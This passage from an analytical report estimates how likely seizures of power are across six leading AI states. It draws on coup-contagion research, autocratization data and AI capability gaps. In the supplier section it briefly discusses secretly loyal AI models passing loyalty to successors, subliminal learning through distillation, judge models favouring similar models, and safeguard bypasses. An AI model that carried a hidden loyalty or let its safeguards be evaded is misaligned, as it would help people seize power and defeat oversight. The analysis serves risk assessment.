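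Møller and colleagues conclude that foreign examples mattered much more than direct pressure from the great powers. Austria was a partial exception, because Mussolini armed and funded a right-wing militia there and advised the chancellor who closed parliament in 1933. But Møller and colleagues also found that foreign examples became far more influential after Hitler took power that year and the balance of power in Europe shifted. On this account, the shifts in power that Gunitsky describes made the examples persuasive, and regime change spread mainly through the kind of imitation Weyland describes.

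Much of this evidence consists of what leaders said and whom they copied. A general who admired Mussolini might have staged a coup anyway, especially in a country like Poland, where governments kept collapsing. The case histories explain the form and timing of takeovers better than they show how many would have happened without a foreign example.

Britain, France, the Low Countries, Switzerland and the Nordic states saw the same examples and went through the same Depression, but their democracies survived except where Germany invaded. In Denmark, the main parties agreed on a package of economic and social reforms on 30 January 1933, the day Hitler became chancellor. In the Netherlands, the slump and the rise of Nazism next door strengthened the main parties' commitment to democracy. The same shock thus raised the risk in some countries and lowered it in others. When a shared cause has such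 opposite effects, it need not lower the aggregate probability below the figure that assumes independence.

Møller and colleagues' theory is also of limited use for understanding leading states. Hitler seized power in one such state, but they treat his takeover as an event outside their theory. They explain its effects on Germany's smaller neighbours, but not why German democracy fell while American democracy survived a slump of similar depth.

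### What the 2026 count can show

The present also looks like a wave. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were autocratizing in 2025, nearly a quarter of the world's total, compared with 12 in 2005. Only 18 were becoming more democratic. The United States, the United Kingdom and Italy were all new on the autocratizing list, which might suggest that a shared shock hit all three in 2025.

That inference is unsafe because of how countries get onto the list. V-Dem looks for yearly falls of more than 0.01 in its index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, and lists a country once the falls add up to more than 0.1. It then dates the start of the episode to the year the decline began. Three countries can therefore join the list together even though their declines began years apart.

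Coincidence is also more likely than it seems. The United States and the United Kingdom are two of the six states in the larger group of AI leaders. If each of the six independently had an average country's chance of being listed, about 25%, there would be a 46% chance that at least two were listed.

The rise from 12 countries to 44 is much harder to attribute to chance, because so large a change would be very unlikely if each country's risk were constant and independent of the others, even accounting for episodes that last several years. Something has linked these countries, but it can't be identified from the count alone. It could be a shared cause, such as social media or slow growth, or would-be autocrats taking encouragement from each other. Some of the rise could also come from a change in measurement, because the scores depend on expert judgement and experts may have become more pessimistic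 everywhere at once. Randahl notes that researchers still disagree about how much the current wave depends on how they measure democracy.

The list of countries behind the total has also changed a good deal. The total has fallen since its peak of 50 in 2021, but some countries, including Russia and Türkiye, left the list because autocratization had succeeded. Most of the 44 cases, including the American one, are erosion rather than seizures of power.

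### How far does this apply to the leading AI states?

Much of the evidence for clustering is about neighbours, but few of the leading AI states are neighbours. By Houle and colleagues' definition, counting only main territories, three of the fifteen pairs among the six states qualify: the United States and Canada, the United Kingdom and France, and China and South Korea. The pair that matters most, the United States and China, does not qualify.

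Distance matters because neighbours tend to have similar economies and so suffer the same crises. The American and Chinese economies are closely connected but very different. In 2009, during the worst global recession since the 1930s, American output shrank while China's grew by about 9%. A slump could endanger both governments at once, but this is less likely than the regional figures in the table above would suggest.

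Evidence on collapsing autocracies covers only some of the possible events in China. A coup against Xi Jinping would count as a breakdown in Houle and colleagues' data, but Xi escaping the last constraints within the party would not appear there. Economic crises, which have been found to weaken autocrats, might even make that second outcome less likely, since a leader short of money may find it harder to dominate his own coalition.

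The finding that neighbours do not trigger breakdowns may not hold for the five democracies on the list. Houle and colleagues argue that foreign examples have two opposite effects on an autocracy, because protesters learn how to topple a ruler and rulers learn how to stop them. Democratization also needs popular demand and the consent of at least part of the elite, whereas a democracy can fall because a few powerful people decide to seize it. Houle and colleagues therefore expect foreign examples to have a more one-sided effect on democracies. Interwar Europe's weaker democracies fit that expectation but its established ones do not, and several of the leading AI states are established democracies.

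The First World War is the best precedent for large, dissimilar states losing their regimes together. The Russian monarchy fell in 1917, and those of Germany and Austria-Hungary followed in November 1918. Russia had fought against the other two, but all three had suffered exhaustion and military failure. Britain, France and the United States fought in the same war, won, and kept their constitutions. A single shock can therefore bring down the regimes of several great powers within two years, but a war between the United States and China would probably not threaten both governments equally.

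## Do seizures of power spread from country to country?

A seizure of power in one state could also directly cause seizures elsewhere, even without a shared shock. Primo de Rivera's seizure of power in Spain may be an example, since he called Mussolini his inspiration. Researchers have tested for such contagion mainly in military coups, which have clear dates and were frequent enough in the twentieth century for statistical analysis.

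Li and Thompson (1975), in *The "Coup Contagion" Hypothesis*, ran the first systematic test of whether coups spread. They counted successful and failed coups in each year from 1946 to 1970, worldwide and in selected regions. If coups were unrelated and equally likely every year, the yearly counts would follow a Poisson distribution with a constant mean. In some regions, a "contagious Poisson" model, which lets the mean vary from year to year, fitted better. In another model, a region's count in one year was correlated with its count in the years before. Li and Thompson called their evidence of regional spread "systematic if not overwhelming" and suggested that news of a coup travels through global and regional networks and encourages plotters elsewhere.

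Neither result shows that one coup caused another. The mean would also vary if some years were dangerous for every government in a region. This is Galton's problem again, and Li and Thompson acknowledged that their Poisson models could not rule it out. Regional counts also don't record which country had the coup. If the same army stages a coup in two successive years, the regional count rises in both years even though no coup has spread to another country. Such repetition is common, and Wilén (2024), in *Contagious Coups In Africa?*, describes coups as contagious within states.

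Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?* (2021), by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Salah Ben Hammou, summarises later studies, which disagreed. Two studies of Africa found that a coup made coups in neighbouring countries more likely, but a study of Latin America over 106 years found that it made them less likely.

### A test with over a million models

Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018) argue in *Are Coups Really Contagious?* that the earlier evidence for contagion came from poor controls. Suppose coups are ten times as common in Latin America as in Europe. A Latin American coup is then ten times as likely as a European one to be followed soon by another in its region, even if no coup influences any other. A test for contagion therefore has to control for each region's usual rate of coups and for changes in that rate over time, and Li and Thompson did neither. Among the later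 regional studies, only the Latin American one controlled for time, and it found no contagion.

The same objection applies to an early study's finding that 38% of first coup attempts in sub-Saharan African countries came in the year after a coup in a neighbouring country. The region had five coups in the first two months of 1966, and with coups that frequent, many countries would have had a neighbour with a recent coup at any given time.

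Miller and colleagues used data on 448 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010. Of these, 221 succeeded, meaning the plotters held power for at least seven days. The main models estimated whether a country was more likely to have an attempt if other countries had recently had successful coups, controlling for region and time.

Researchers must still choose, for example, whether to count foreign coups over the past one, two, five or ten years, and whether to control for income, growth or army size. Miller and colleagues ran every combination of sixteen such choices, a technique called extreme bounds analysis, for each of seven possible connections between countries: being in the same region, being neighbours, the distance between their capitals, military alliances, trade volume, membership of the same cluster of trading partners, and a shared official language.

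Of the nearly 1.2 million models, 2.1% showed a statistically significant increase in coup attempts after coups abroad. If coups had no effect on each other, about 2.5% of independent tests would show such an increase by chance. The average estimate was slightly negative for six of the seven kinds of connection between countries. The exception was trade, where 80% of the estimates were positive and about one in six was significant, though the average was still well within its margin of error. Trade is also the connection that best fits the United States and China, which trade heavily but are neither neighbours nor allies.

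The million models all reuse the same 448 attempts, so they are not independent evidence. They show that the result does not depend on one convenient choice of model, but a weak effect could remain undetected. The method can detect spread, though. When Miller and colleagues applied it to other events, they found that protests spread and that democratic transitions spread within regions. Results for strikes within regions were positive in models that controlled only for a steady trend and negative in models that controlled for each year separately. The positive results probably came from events that affected many countries in the same year, rather than from contagion.

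The definition of a coup is a more serious limitation for the leading AI states. The data include only attempts to remove the sitting executive, so they omit self-coups and gradual takeovers, in which the executive stays. The best evidence against contagion therefore covers only one of the three routes to illegitimate power, and Davidson expects AI to help executives first.

### How governments respond to coups abroad

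Contagion could exist but be hard to detect if a foreign coup both encourages plotters and puts rulers on their guard. When Miller and colleagues predicted successful coups instead of attempts, 95% of their regional estimates were negative and 40% were significantly negative. This would make sense if rulers protect themselves after a neighbouring ruler is overthrown.

Political scientists call such protection coup-proofing. Its main form is counterbalancing, in which a ruler divides the armed forces into rival organisations so that no commander can act alone. Miller and colleagues found that coups in a region predict more counterbalancing over the next five years. If an additional 10% of the region's countries have a coup each year, a country's effective number of military organisations rises by about 0.1, a modest change. But countries with more military organisations did not have fewer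 coups, and leaving out countries that had recently changed how many they had did not change the results on contagion. Counterbalancing therefore can't be hiding contagion, although other precautions might be.

Rulers also seem to be selective about whom they learn from. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, studied the years 1976 to 2005 and found that leaders copy counterbalancing from countries with a similar history of coups, but not from countries that are merely fellow non-democracies. Counterbalancing divides the army, which then fights less well, and it raises the risk of civil war, so a ruler who has never faced a coup has less reason to do it. This suggests that the United States or Canada might not strengthen its safeguards after a seizure in a country it considers very different. However, a seizure in Beijing would attract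 far more attention than any coup in these data.

Other responses can be much faster than reorganising an army. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Revisiting Coup Contagion* reports that Cameroon's president announced a reshuffle of senior defence officials within a day of the 2023 coup in neighbouring Gabon. After soldiers removed Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe in 2017, Uganda's president quickly announced a pay rise for the army. Rwanda's president retired twelve generals and hundreds of other soldiers on the day of Gabon's coup, but the timing may be a coincidence, because he is unlikely to have arranged so many departures in a few hours.

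Powell also found, with Curtis Bell, that arrests for plotting rise after coup attempts in neighbouring countries. More people could be plotting, or rulers could be looking harder for plots or using the foreign attempt as an excuse to jail rivals. Beardsley and Koga's *The Spatial Dependence of Coups* models governments and plotters together. Initial results, reported in a conference abstract, suggest that both respond to coup attempts in neighbouring countries. If so, the small average effect in other studies could be the result of two larger effects that offset each other.

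### The African coups since 2020

Soldiers carried out eleven successful coups in nine African countries between 2020 and the end of 2025. Miller and colleagues' data end before this wave, so it has revived the argument over whether coups spread from country to country.

*The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Singh 2022) attributes the cluster of coup attempts between February 2021 and February 2022 to countries that were already prone to coups. The attempts took place in eight countries, seven of them African. All eight were among the countries with the most attempts since 1950, and six had seen another attempt in the previous ten years, so plotters there did not need a foreign example to know that a coup could work. Singh had also interviewed West African officers who had plotted coups. They knew about coups abroad but said that their decisions depended on conditions at home, above all in the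 army. People don't always know or admit what influenced them, but these officers' accounts are more direct evidence of how plotters decide than any statistical model.

Benin fits this explanation less well. On 7 December 2025, less than two weeks after a coup in Guinea-Bissau, soldiers in Benin announced on television that they had taken power, but their attempt failed. Benin had not had a coup attempt in fifty years, according to Chatham House's *West Africa needs regional solutions to combat the escalating Sahel security crisis* (2025). The timing suggests imitation, but this is only one case, a coup usually takes time to organise, and violence from the Sahel had already spread into the north of West Africa's coastal states.

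In allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, published that month, Ben Hammou and Powell argue that plotters do learn from foreign coups, but slowly. Their main example is the Free Officers, who overthrew Egypt's king in 1952. Officers elsewhere copied them only after Gamal Abdel Nasser, the movement's leader, had become a hero across the region. The first successful imitation was in Iraq in 1958, and Libya's followed in 1969. Ben Hammou and Powell say statistical tests miss this because they usually look for spread within one to three years.

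That criticism applies only partly to Miller and colleagues, who also tried windows of five and ten years. A ten-year window includes Iraq but not Libya. A theory that allows a delay of six years in one case and seventeen in another is also very hard to refute, because almost any coup will have a precedent within that time. The Egyptian example still shows that what happens after a coup can matter more than the coup itself.

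Ben Hammou and Powell think the important lesson of the recent wave of African coups was that plotters faced few consequences. Other governments barely reacted when Zimbabwe's army removed Mugabe, and they responded mildly to Chad's military takeover in 2021. The coup leaders in Chad and Gabon later consolidated their power through elections, although African Union rules bar coup leaders from standing. Public support for army rule has also grown, rising in Benin from under 11% in a survey round that ended in 2013 to about a third.

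Singh agrees that the penalties for coups have weakened. He and Ben Hammou disagree about whether plotters learn from particular coups, which would be contagion, or all face lower penalties at the same time, which would be a common shock.

Fear of contagion can also lead outsiders to stop a coup. The coup in Benin collapsed within a day. The Soufan Center's *Putschists in West Africa* (2025) reports that loyal troops resisted it and a Nigerian-led West African standby force struck the plotters. IRIS, a French research institute, explains that the risk of further coups forced the regional bloc to consider intervening. No outside force could do the same in Washington or Beijing, so the leading AI states would lack this restraint on contagion.

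The failed coup in Benin did not prevent an attempt in neighboring Niger, where soldiers tried in August 2026 to overthrow the junta that had ruled since 2023. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), also by Ben Hammou, traces the attempt to grievances inside the army. Frontline soldiers had suffered heavy losses against jihadist groups and had little say in how their generals fought the war. The article explains the attempt entirely by domestic causes, much as Singh would.

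### Would AI make seizures of power easier to copy?

Miller and colleagues offer an explanation of why protests spread and coups do not. Protesters are mostly amateurs who need to know that thousands of strangers will join them, and seeing an uprising succeed abroad can persuade them that this is possible. Officers already know how to use force, and a few of them can plan a coup in a private meeting. Its success then depends on institutions and personal loyalties in their own country. In Singh's theory, each soldier wants to join the side that the other soldiers will join. A soldier in Benin learns very little from a coup in Mali about what his own comrades will do.

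AI could weaken this explanation. If AI systems replaced many soldiers and officials, the success of a seizure would depend less on human loyalties and more on who controls the systems and how well their safeguards work. Loyalties are specific to each army, but several governments might buy the same systems or rely on the same kind of safeguard. A seizure in one of these countries would then be evidence about whether one could succeed in the others. Nobody has yet seized a state this way, so the argument rests on reasoning about the mechanism, with no direct evidence for or against it.

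Officers' existing expertise would matter less too. Armies have centuries of experience with coups, but no one knows whether a small group can take over a modern state with AI in place of supporters. The first success would show everyone that it is possible, so even plotters who never learned the method would know it was worth trying. If the method was technical, some plotters might be able to reproduce it.

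But news of a seizure would reach defenders as well as imitators. A government could probably fix a weakness in its software faster than it could change the loyalties of its army. Successful plotters would have good reason to keep their method secret. The United States and China develop their own frontier models and run their own military systems, so a method that worked in one might fail in the other. American allies that use American systems could be more exposed to a seizure in Washington than China would be. Only a few people in any country are likely to have the access an imitator would need, both to very capable AI and to the institutions that depend on it.

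Coup-proofing, the usual defence, protects the ruler from everyone else and could even make matters worse. If a president responded to a foreign coup by taking personal control of his country's military AI, it would be harder for a general to overthrow him but easier for him to overthrow the constitution. Foreign seizures might therefore reduce the risk of military coups while increasing the risk of self-coups. This cannot be tested with the existing data, which exclude self-coups.

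The effect of a first AI-enabled seizure of power on the risk in other countries depends largely on whether imitators or defenders act faster. There is no good basis for a precise estimate, and plausible effects range from a large increase in risk to a decrease.

### Why contagion comes too late to affect the first seizure

A seizure of power can spread among the leading AI states only after it has happened in one of them, so contagion among these states cannot change the chance that at least one of them has a seizure of power.

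Suppose, for illustration, that two states each have a hazard of 1% a year for ten years. They are independent until one has a seizure, and then the other's hazard rises tenfold, to 10% a year. Until the first seizure, the combined hazard is 2% a year, so

P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−0.02 × 10) = 18.1%

The tenfold increase does not appear in the calculation. It does appear in each state's own probability, because a state can have a seizure either before the other or after it. Each state is equally likely to be first, so its chance of going first is half of 18.1%, or 9.1%. To find its chance of going second, let λ be the original hazard, μ the raised hazard and T the length of the window. If the other state has its seizure at time t, the state has T − t years left at the higher hazard. Adding up over all possible times gives

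P(second) = ∫₀ᵀ λ exp(−2λt) × [1 − exp(−μ(T − t))] dt = 3.4%

Each state's own probability is therefore 9.1% + 3.4% = 12.5%, compared with 9.5% without contagion. A forecaster who correctly estimated 12.5% for each state but assumed independence would get 1 − 0.875², or 23.4%, which is more than five percentage points too high.

The table repeats the calculation for other effects of the first seizure. The last column applies the independence formula to each state's own probability.

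| Other state's hazard after the first seizure | Each state's own probability | Seizures in both | At least one | Independence formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to zero | 9.1% | 0% | 18.1% | 17.3% |
| Stays at 1% a year | 9.5% | 0.9% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Rises tenfold | 12.5% | 6.9% | 18.1% | 23.4% |
| Rises a hundredfold | 17.3% | 16.5% | 18.1% | 31.6% |

The chance of at least one seizure is 18.1% in every row, while the chance of two ranges from zero to 16.5%.

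Contagion thus needs different treatment from a common shock. In the earlier five-state example, calm-period figures made the total far too low because they left out the shock, but with contagion alone, leaving it out is correct. The forecaster needs each state's hazard given that no leading state has yet had a seizure, and can then add these hazards as usual. This works for any number of states and for any effect that begins only after the first seizure, including a rival government's response to it.

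It can be hard to tell whether a published estimate of one country's risk accounts for the possibility of an earlier seizure of power in another. Someone who gives the United States a 12.5% chance of a seizure over ten years, for example, may or may not have allowed for one happening in China first. A clearer question would be how likely a seizure is in the United States if no other leading state has one first.

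### When spread can cause the first seizure

A seizure of power elsewhere can act as a common shock to the leading states, raising their risk before any of them has had a seizure. Suppose a coup in another country at the end of year five doubled the hazard in both leading states for the rest of the decade. Their combined hazard over the decade would be 0.02 × 5 + 0.04 × 5 = 0.30, and the chance of at least one seizure would be 25.9% instead of 18.1%.

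The effect of contagion on the total therefore depends on which states are listed. If the list contains only the United States and China, a seizure in South Korea could spread to them and raise the total. On the six-state list, South Korea's seizure would already count as the first event, so any later spread would not change the total. The results of Miller and colleagues give little reason to expect ordinary coups in distant countries to have much effect on the leading states. A seizure that relied on AI would be more worrying, wherever it happened, because plotters in leading states might learn more from it.

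Failed attempts are another exception. They don't count as seizures, but they can still change what people in other countries believe, which could lower or raise the risk there. Ben Hammou told ADF Magazine that others are less likely to follow when plotters fail and face harsh consequences. If a failed attempt at the end of year five halved the hazard in both states, the total would fall from 18.1% to 13.9%. But an attempt that nearly succeeded could show others what to do differently. Miller and colleagues found that failed coups abroad had no clear effect on attempts, so for ordinary coups there is little reason to adjust the total either way.

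A gradual takeover can influence other countries before it is complete. A president who packs the courts and ignores the legislature without consequences sets an example, perhaps years before observers agree that he has escaped every limit on his power. A takeover completed before the forecast window opens can also influence other countries during it. A forecaster who believes that Xi Jinping has already established personal rule should therefore include any effect of China's example in the other states' hazards from the first day.

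## Which AI developments could affect several leading states at once?

A common shock, unlike contagion, can cause the first seizure of power among the leading states. AI could produce such a shock in at least five ways, which differ in which states they would affect and how strong the evidence for them is.

### Capabilities that arrive almost together

AI makes it easier to seize power once it can replace the people a plotter would otherwise have to persuade. If American and Chinese developers build such AI within months of each other, the risk rises in both states at nearly the same time. The other leading states would soon face the same risk as they bought American models or downloaded Chinese ones.

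In 2026 the best public Chinese models were roughly four to nine months behind the American frontier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 in April and put it about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched overall an American model released six months earlier, and in hacking one released four months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

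In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute concluded China had caught up. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models.

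By the end of the year the gap looked wider again. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), by the entrepreneur 祁 (2026), reports that the best Chinese model scored 47 on a widely used index and the best American model scored 65. After the index switched to harder and less public tests in late October, the same Chinese model dropped from fourth in the world to twelfth. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

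The choice of test also explains why China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at only about 3% in October. Leading models now answer nearly every question on older tests correctly, so their scores are close together. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 98% on a set of competition mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

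Estimates in months have a different weakness. Companies release models weeks or months apart, so the answer depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the American model just above it or just below it, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Public models probably also understate the American lead. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that the Chinese developer Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them.

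These disagreements hardly matter for a ten-year estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that the dangerous level of capability is certain to arrive in the United States during the decade and is equally likely to arrive at any time within it. If China follows seven months later, there is a 94% chance that it also gets there before the decade ends. If it follows fourteen months later, the chance is 88%. The lag matters much more for a one-year forecast, or if a head start of a few months is enough to win a lasting advantage.

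The United States and China could be further apart in adopting AI than in AI capability. A loyal AI workforce is dangerous only once an army or a civil service depends on it, and no public measure shows how many months apart the two governments are in reaching that point. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Reuters reported that October that about a dozen Chinese military tenders had named DeepSeek. Neither fact shows how many soldiers or officials AI has replaced. If one government took three years longer than the other to deploy dangerous systems, the share of cases in which both did so within the decade would fall to 70%.

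### Shared suppliers

A government that relies on another country's AI also takes on that AI's hidden faults. 80,000 Hours describes how a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty to the later systems it helps build, until loyal systems are used in governments and armies. Separately, an attacker with a strong lead in hacking could disable or take over many military systems at once.

If a client state such as Canada used a model secretly loyal to an American executive, the model would help that executive, and Canada might come under foreign influence without any Canadian seizing power. But anyone who found an accidental flaw in the model could exploit it, including an official in Ottawa who wanted to seize power himself. Flaws are therefore more likely than secret loyalties to cause separate seizures of power in several countries.

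America's allies have few suppliers to choose from. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading developers in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China. A French ministry that wants a domestic supplier can use Mistral, but it has to accept a weaker model. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Mistral's Medium 3 was about 12 points below OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier in 2025. Epoch AI likens a difference of 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

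Governments that rely on the same AI supplier can also lose access at the same time. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's strongest models to citizens, and that Anthropic suspended access to one of them. If several allied governments had built their defences against hacking or fraud around those models, they would all have been exposed in the same week.

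Using several suppliers protects a government only if their models fail in different ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random errors would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models improve, and that a model used as a judge gives higher scores to models similar to itself. A government that uses one AI system to check another could therefore get too favourable a result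 if the two are similar.

These studies measure wrong answers on tests, and two models could get the same fact wrong without being vulnerable to the same attack. American and Chinese models have differed widely in security. NIST (2025), the American standards agency that CAISI belongs to, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The difference may be shrinking, because none of the published attacks that CAISI tried in 2026 hijacked GLM-5.2 when it was working as an agent.

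China uses its own models, so a flaw in an American product would seldom reach its government directly. It could arrive indirectly through distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of a stronger one. 祁 recounts Anthropic's February 2026 allegation that people linked to three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The companies have not publicly confirmed the details, and how much they gained is disputed. The head of the testing company Arena told The Information that Kimi K3 challenges the view that Chinese models advance simply by distillation.

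Distillation can pass on a model's preferences as well as its skills. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had no visible connection to owls. The effect disappeared when the two models were built on different base models, as American and Chinese models generally are. A hidden loyalty would therefore be unlikely to spread between American and Chinese models in this way, but ordinary mistakes and habits that show in the text could.

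Chinese models also reach other countries as open-weight releases that anyone can download and run. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% in 2025, and that the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. No one can cut off a government's access to a model it runs on its own machines, but the model still has any flaws it was released with. The government can also remove the model's safeguards, as CAISI notes, which would help an official planning to seize power.

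Two policies could change how far a flaw spreads. NIST describes an agreement under which CAISI will help evaluate models before federal agencies buy them. That should catch careless faults, although 80,000 Hours warns that even rigorous testing might miss a secret loyalty. The White House has also been drafting plans to make other countries choose between American and Chinese AI, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). That would tie allies more closely to American suppliers and separate them further from China.

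### Automation and the need for citizens

Governments need people to work, pay taxes and not rebel, so even selfish rulers have a reason to look after them. 80,000 Hours argues that automation could remove this reason. If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, a ruler would lose little by ignoring everyone else, and strikes would lose their force. This change could affect every leading state no matter who made the AI, unlike a flaw in one company's product.

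Oil is the closest historical parallel to automation, since it also gives rulers an income that doesn't depend on their citizens. Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Haber and Menaldo followed countries over many decades in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Norway was a secure democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Automation could make rulers even less dependent on their citizens than oil does, because an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials.

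The labour market shows only early signs of such a change. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations after late 2022. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours, with margins of error that ruled out average effects above 1%.

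These results are compatible, because firms can hire fewer beginners without cutting anyone's pay. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) mentions a 20% fall in "entry jobs" but does not say which jobs or where. The figure is close to the fall Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young American software developers, and far too large to be true of beginners in general. Both studies cover a period when AI agents could do much less on their own than they can now.

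None of this comes close to freeing a government from its taxpayers. Income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of American federal revenue. In China, personal income tax supplies under a tenth of tax revenue, although workers and employers also pay social insurance contributions. The loss of wages would therefore affect the two governments differently. In a survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2047, but put the full automation of every occupation as late as 2116. Progress since the survey has been faster than many respondents expected. Even so, automation is more likely to raise every state's risk slowly than to cause a sudden shock in the next few years. Distributing taxes on AI profits directly to citizens, or having strong courts and elections, could weaken the link between automation and this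 risk.

### Surveillance technology and trade

AI can help a ruler find and deter opponents, and a state that has developed such tools can sell them. The best evidence that they work comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of almost three million government contracts with 9,267 reported incidents of unrest. It found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. Because people protest less in the rain, the paper used the weather to test whether the technology worked. In weather that would normally bring protesters out, places that had bought more of the technology had less unrest.

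*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same researchers, covers 1,636 AI export deals to 136 countries, including 201 Chinese deals for facial recognition and 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than established democracies to buy facial recognition from China, especially in years when they had unrest at home. American AI exports showed no such pattern. Purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but the study doesn't show that the technology caused the decline, because a government that was already becoming more repressive might both weaken its courts and buy cameras.

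Trade in surveillance technology only weakly connects regime risk across the leading AI states. China is the main seller, and the other five are unlike the countries that turned to Chinese surveillance during unrest. All five can make similar tools or buy them elsewhere. The technology is more likely to affect the states' combined risk by helping someone seize power in a country outside the group, which might then set an example.

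Even within one state, surveillance can raise some risks while lowering others. Crowds in Seoul helped stop Yoon in December 2024, so cameras that keep people off the streets would help a president who had cancelled an election. Cameras would also help a ruler spot plotters, which lowers the risk of a coup against him. *AI-tocracy* measured public unrest, so it provides little evidence about whether generals or party elders can still remove a leader.

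### A sudden shift in power between states

AI could also change the balance of power so quickly that several governments come under strain at once, as in Gunitsky's theory of hegemonic shocks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts rapid change because the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by humans. A state whose AI helps build better AI might pull far ahead of the others.

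Some evidence suggests that this has begun inside companies. 祁 reports an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably in large part because the company uses AI in its own research. If all American developers sped up that much and Chinese developers kept to the old pace, the American lead would grow by about eleven months of Chinese progress every year. The lead did not grow at that rate through mid-2026. GLM-5.2 was only four to six months behind after eight months of the faster pace, so Chinese developers must have sped up too. The wider gap in November may be the first sign of a change, or it may only reflect a harder test and the timing of releases.

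One state pulling ahead is the only cause on the list that might push American and Chinese risk in opposite directions. The leader would have more powerful systems for someone to misuse, while the follower would have weaker systems but perhaps a more frightened government. If, for illustration, each state is equally likely to pull ahead, and the leader then has a 10% chance of a seizure and the follower 4%, the chance of at least one seizure is 13.6%. It would be 13.5% if the states were independent at 7% each. An effect like this can therefore be real but barely change the chance of at least one seizure. Risk in the four smaller states would probably move together, since all are American allies and would gain or lose security with the United States.

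### Which states are most closely linked?

The links are probably stronger among the United States and its allies than between the United States and China. This is a judgement, because nobody has measured how any of these causes affects seizures of power in two states at once.

| Possible common cause | United States and its allies | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities arriving together | Strong, since allies use American models | Strong over a decade, weaker over a year |
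| Shared suppliers | Strong | Weak, mainly through distillation |
| Automation | Moderate and gradual | Moderate and gradual |
| Trade in surveillance technology | Weak | Weak |
| Sudden shift in power | Moderate, often in the same direction | Uncertain, possibly in opposite directions |

Canada and the United Kingdom are likely to be the allies closest to the United States, and Google DeepMind also does much of its work in Britain. France and South Korea have more of their own AI industry, which would protect them from a fault in an American model if their governments used domestic models instead.

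A forecaster who applies one correlation to every pair of states will misjudge the most important pair, the United States and China. The six states form fifteen pairs, ten among the United States and its four allies and five that include China. Suppose, again for illustration, that the correlation is 0.20 for each of the ten and 0.05 for each of the five, which makes the average 0.15. If the United States has a 5% chance of a seizure and China 4%, the average correlation gives a 0.84% chance of seizures in both, while the correct correlation of 0.05 gives 0.41%. The chance of at least one seizure in the two states hardly changes, at 8.2% with the average and 8.6% with the correct correlation. After a seizure in the United States, however, the forecaster would put the chance of one in China at 17% when it should be 8%.

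## How does rivalry between leading states change their risks?

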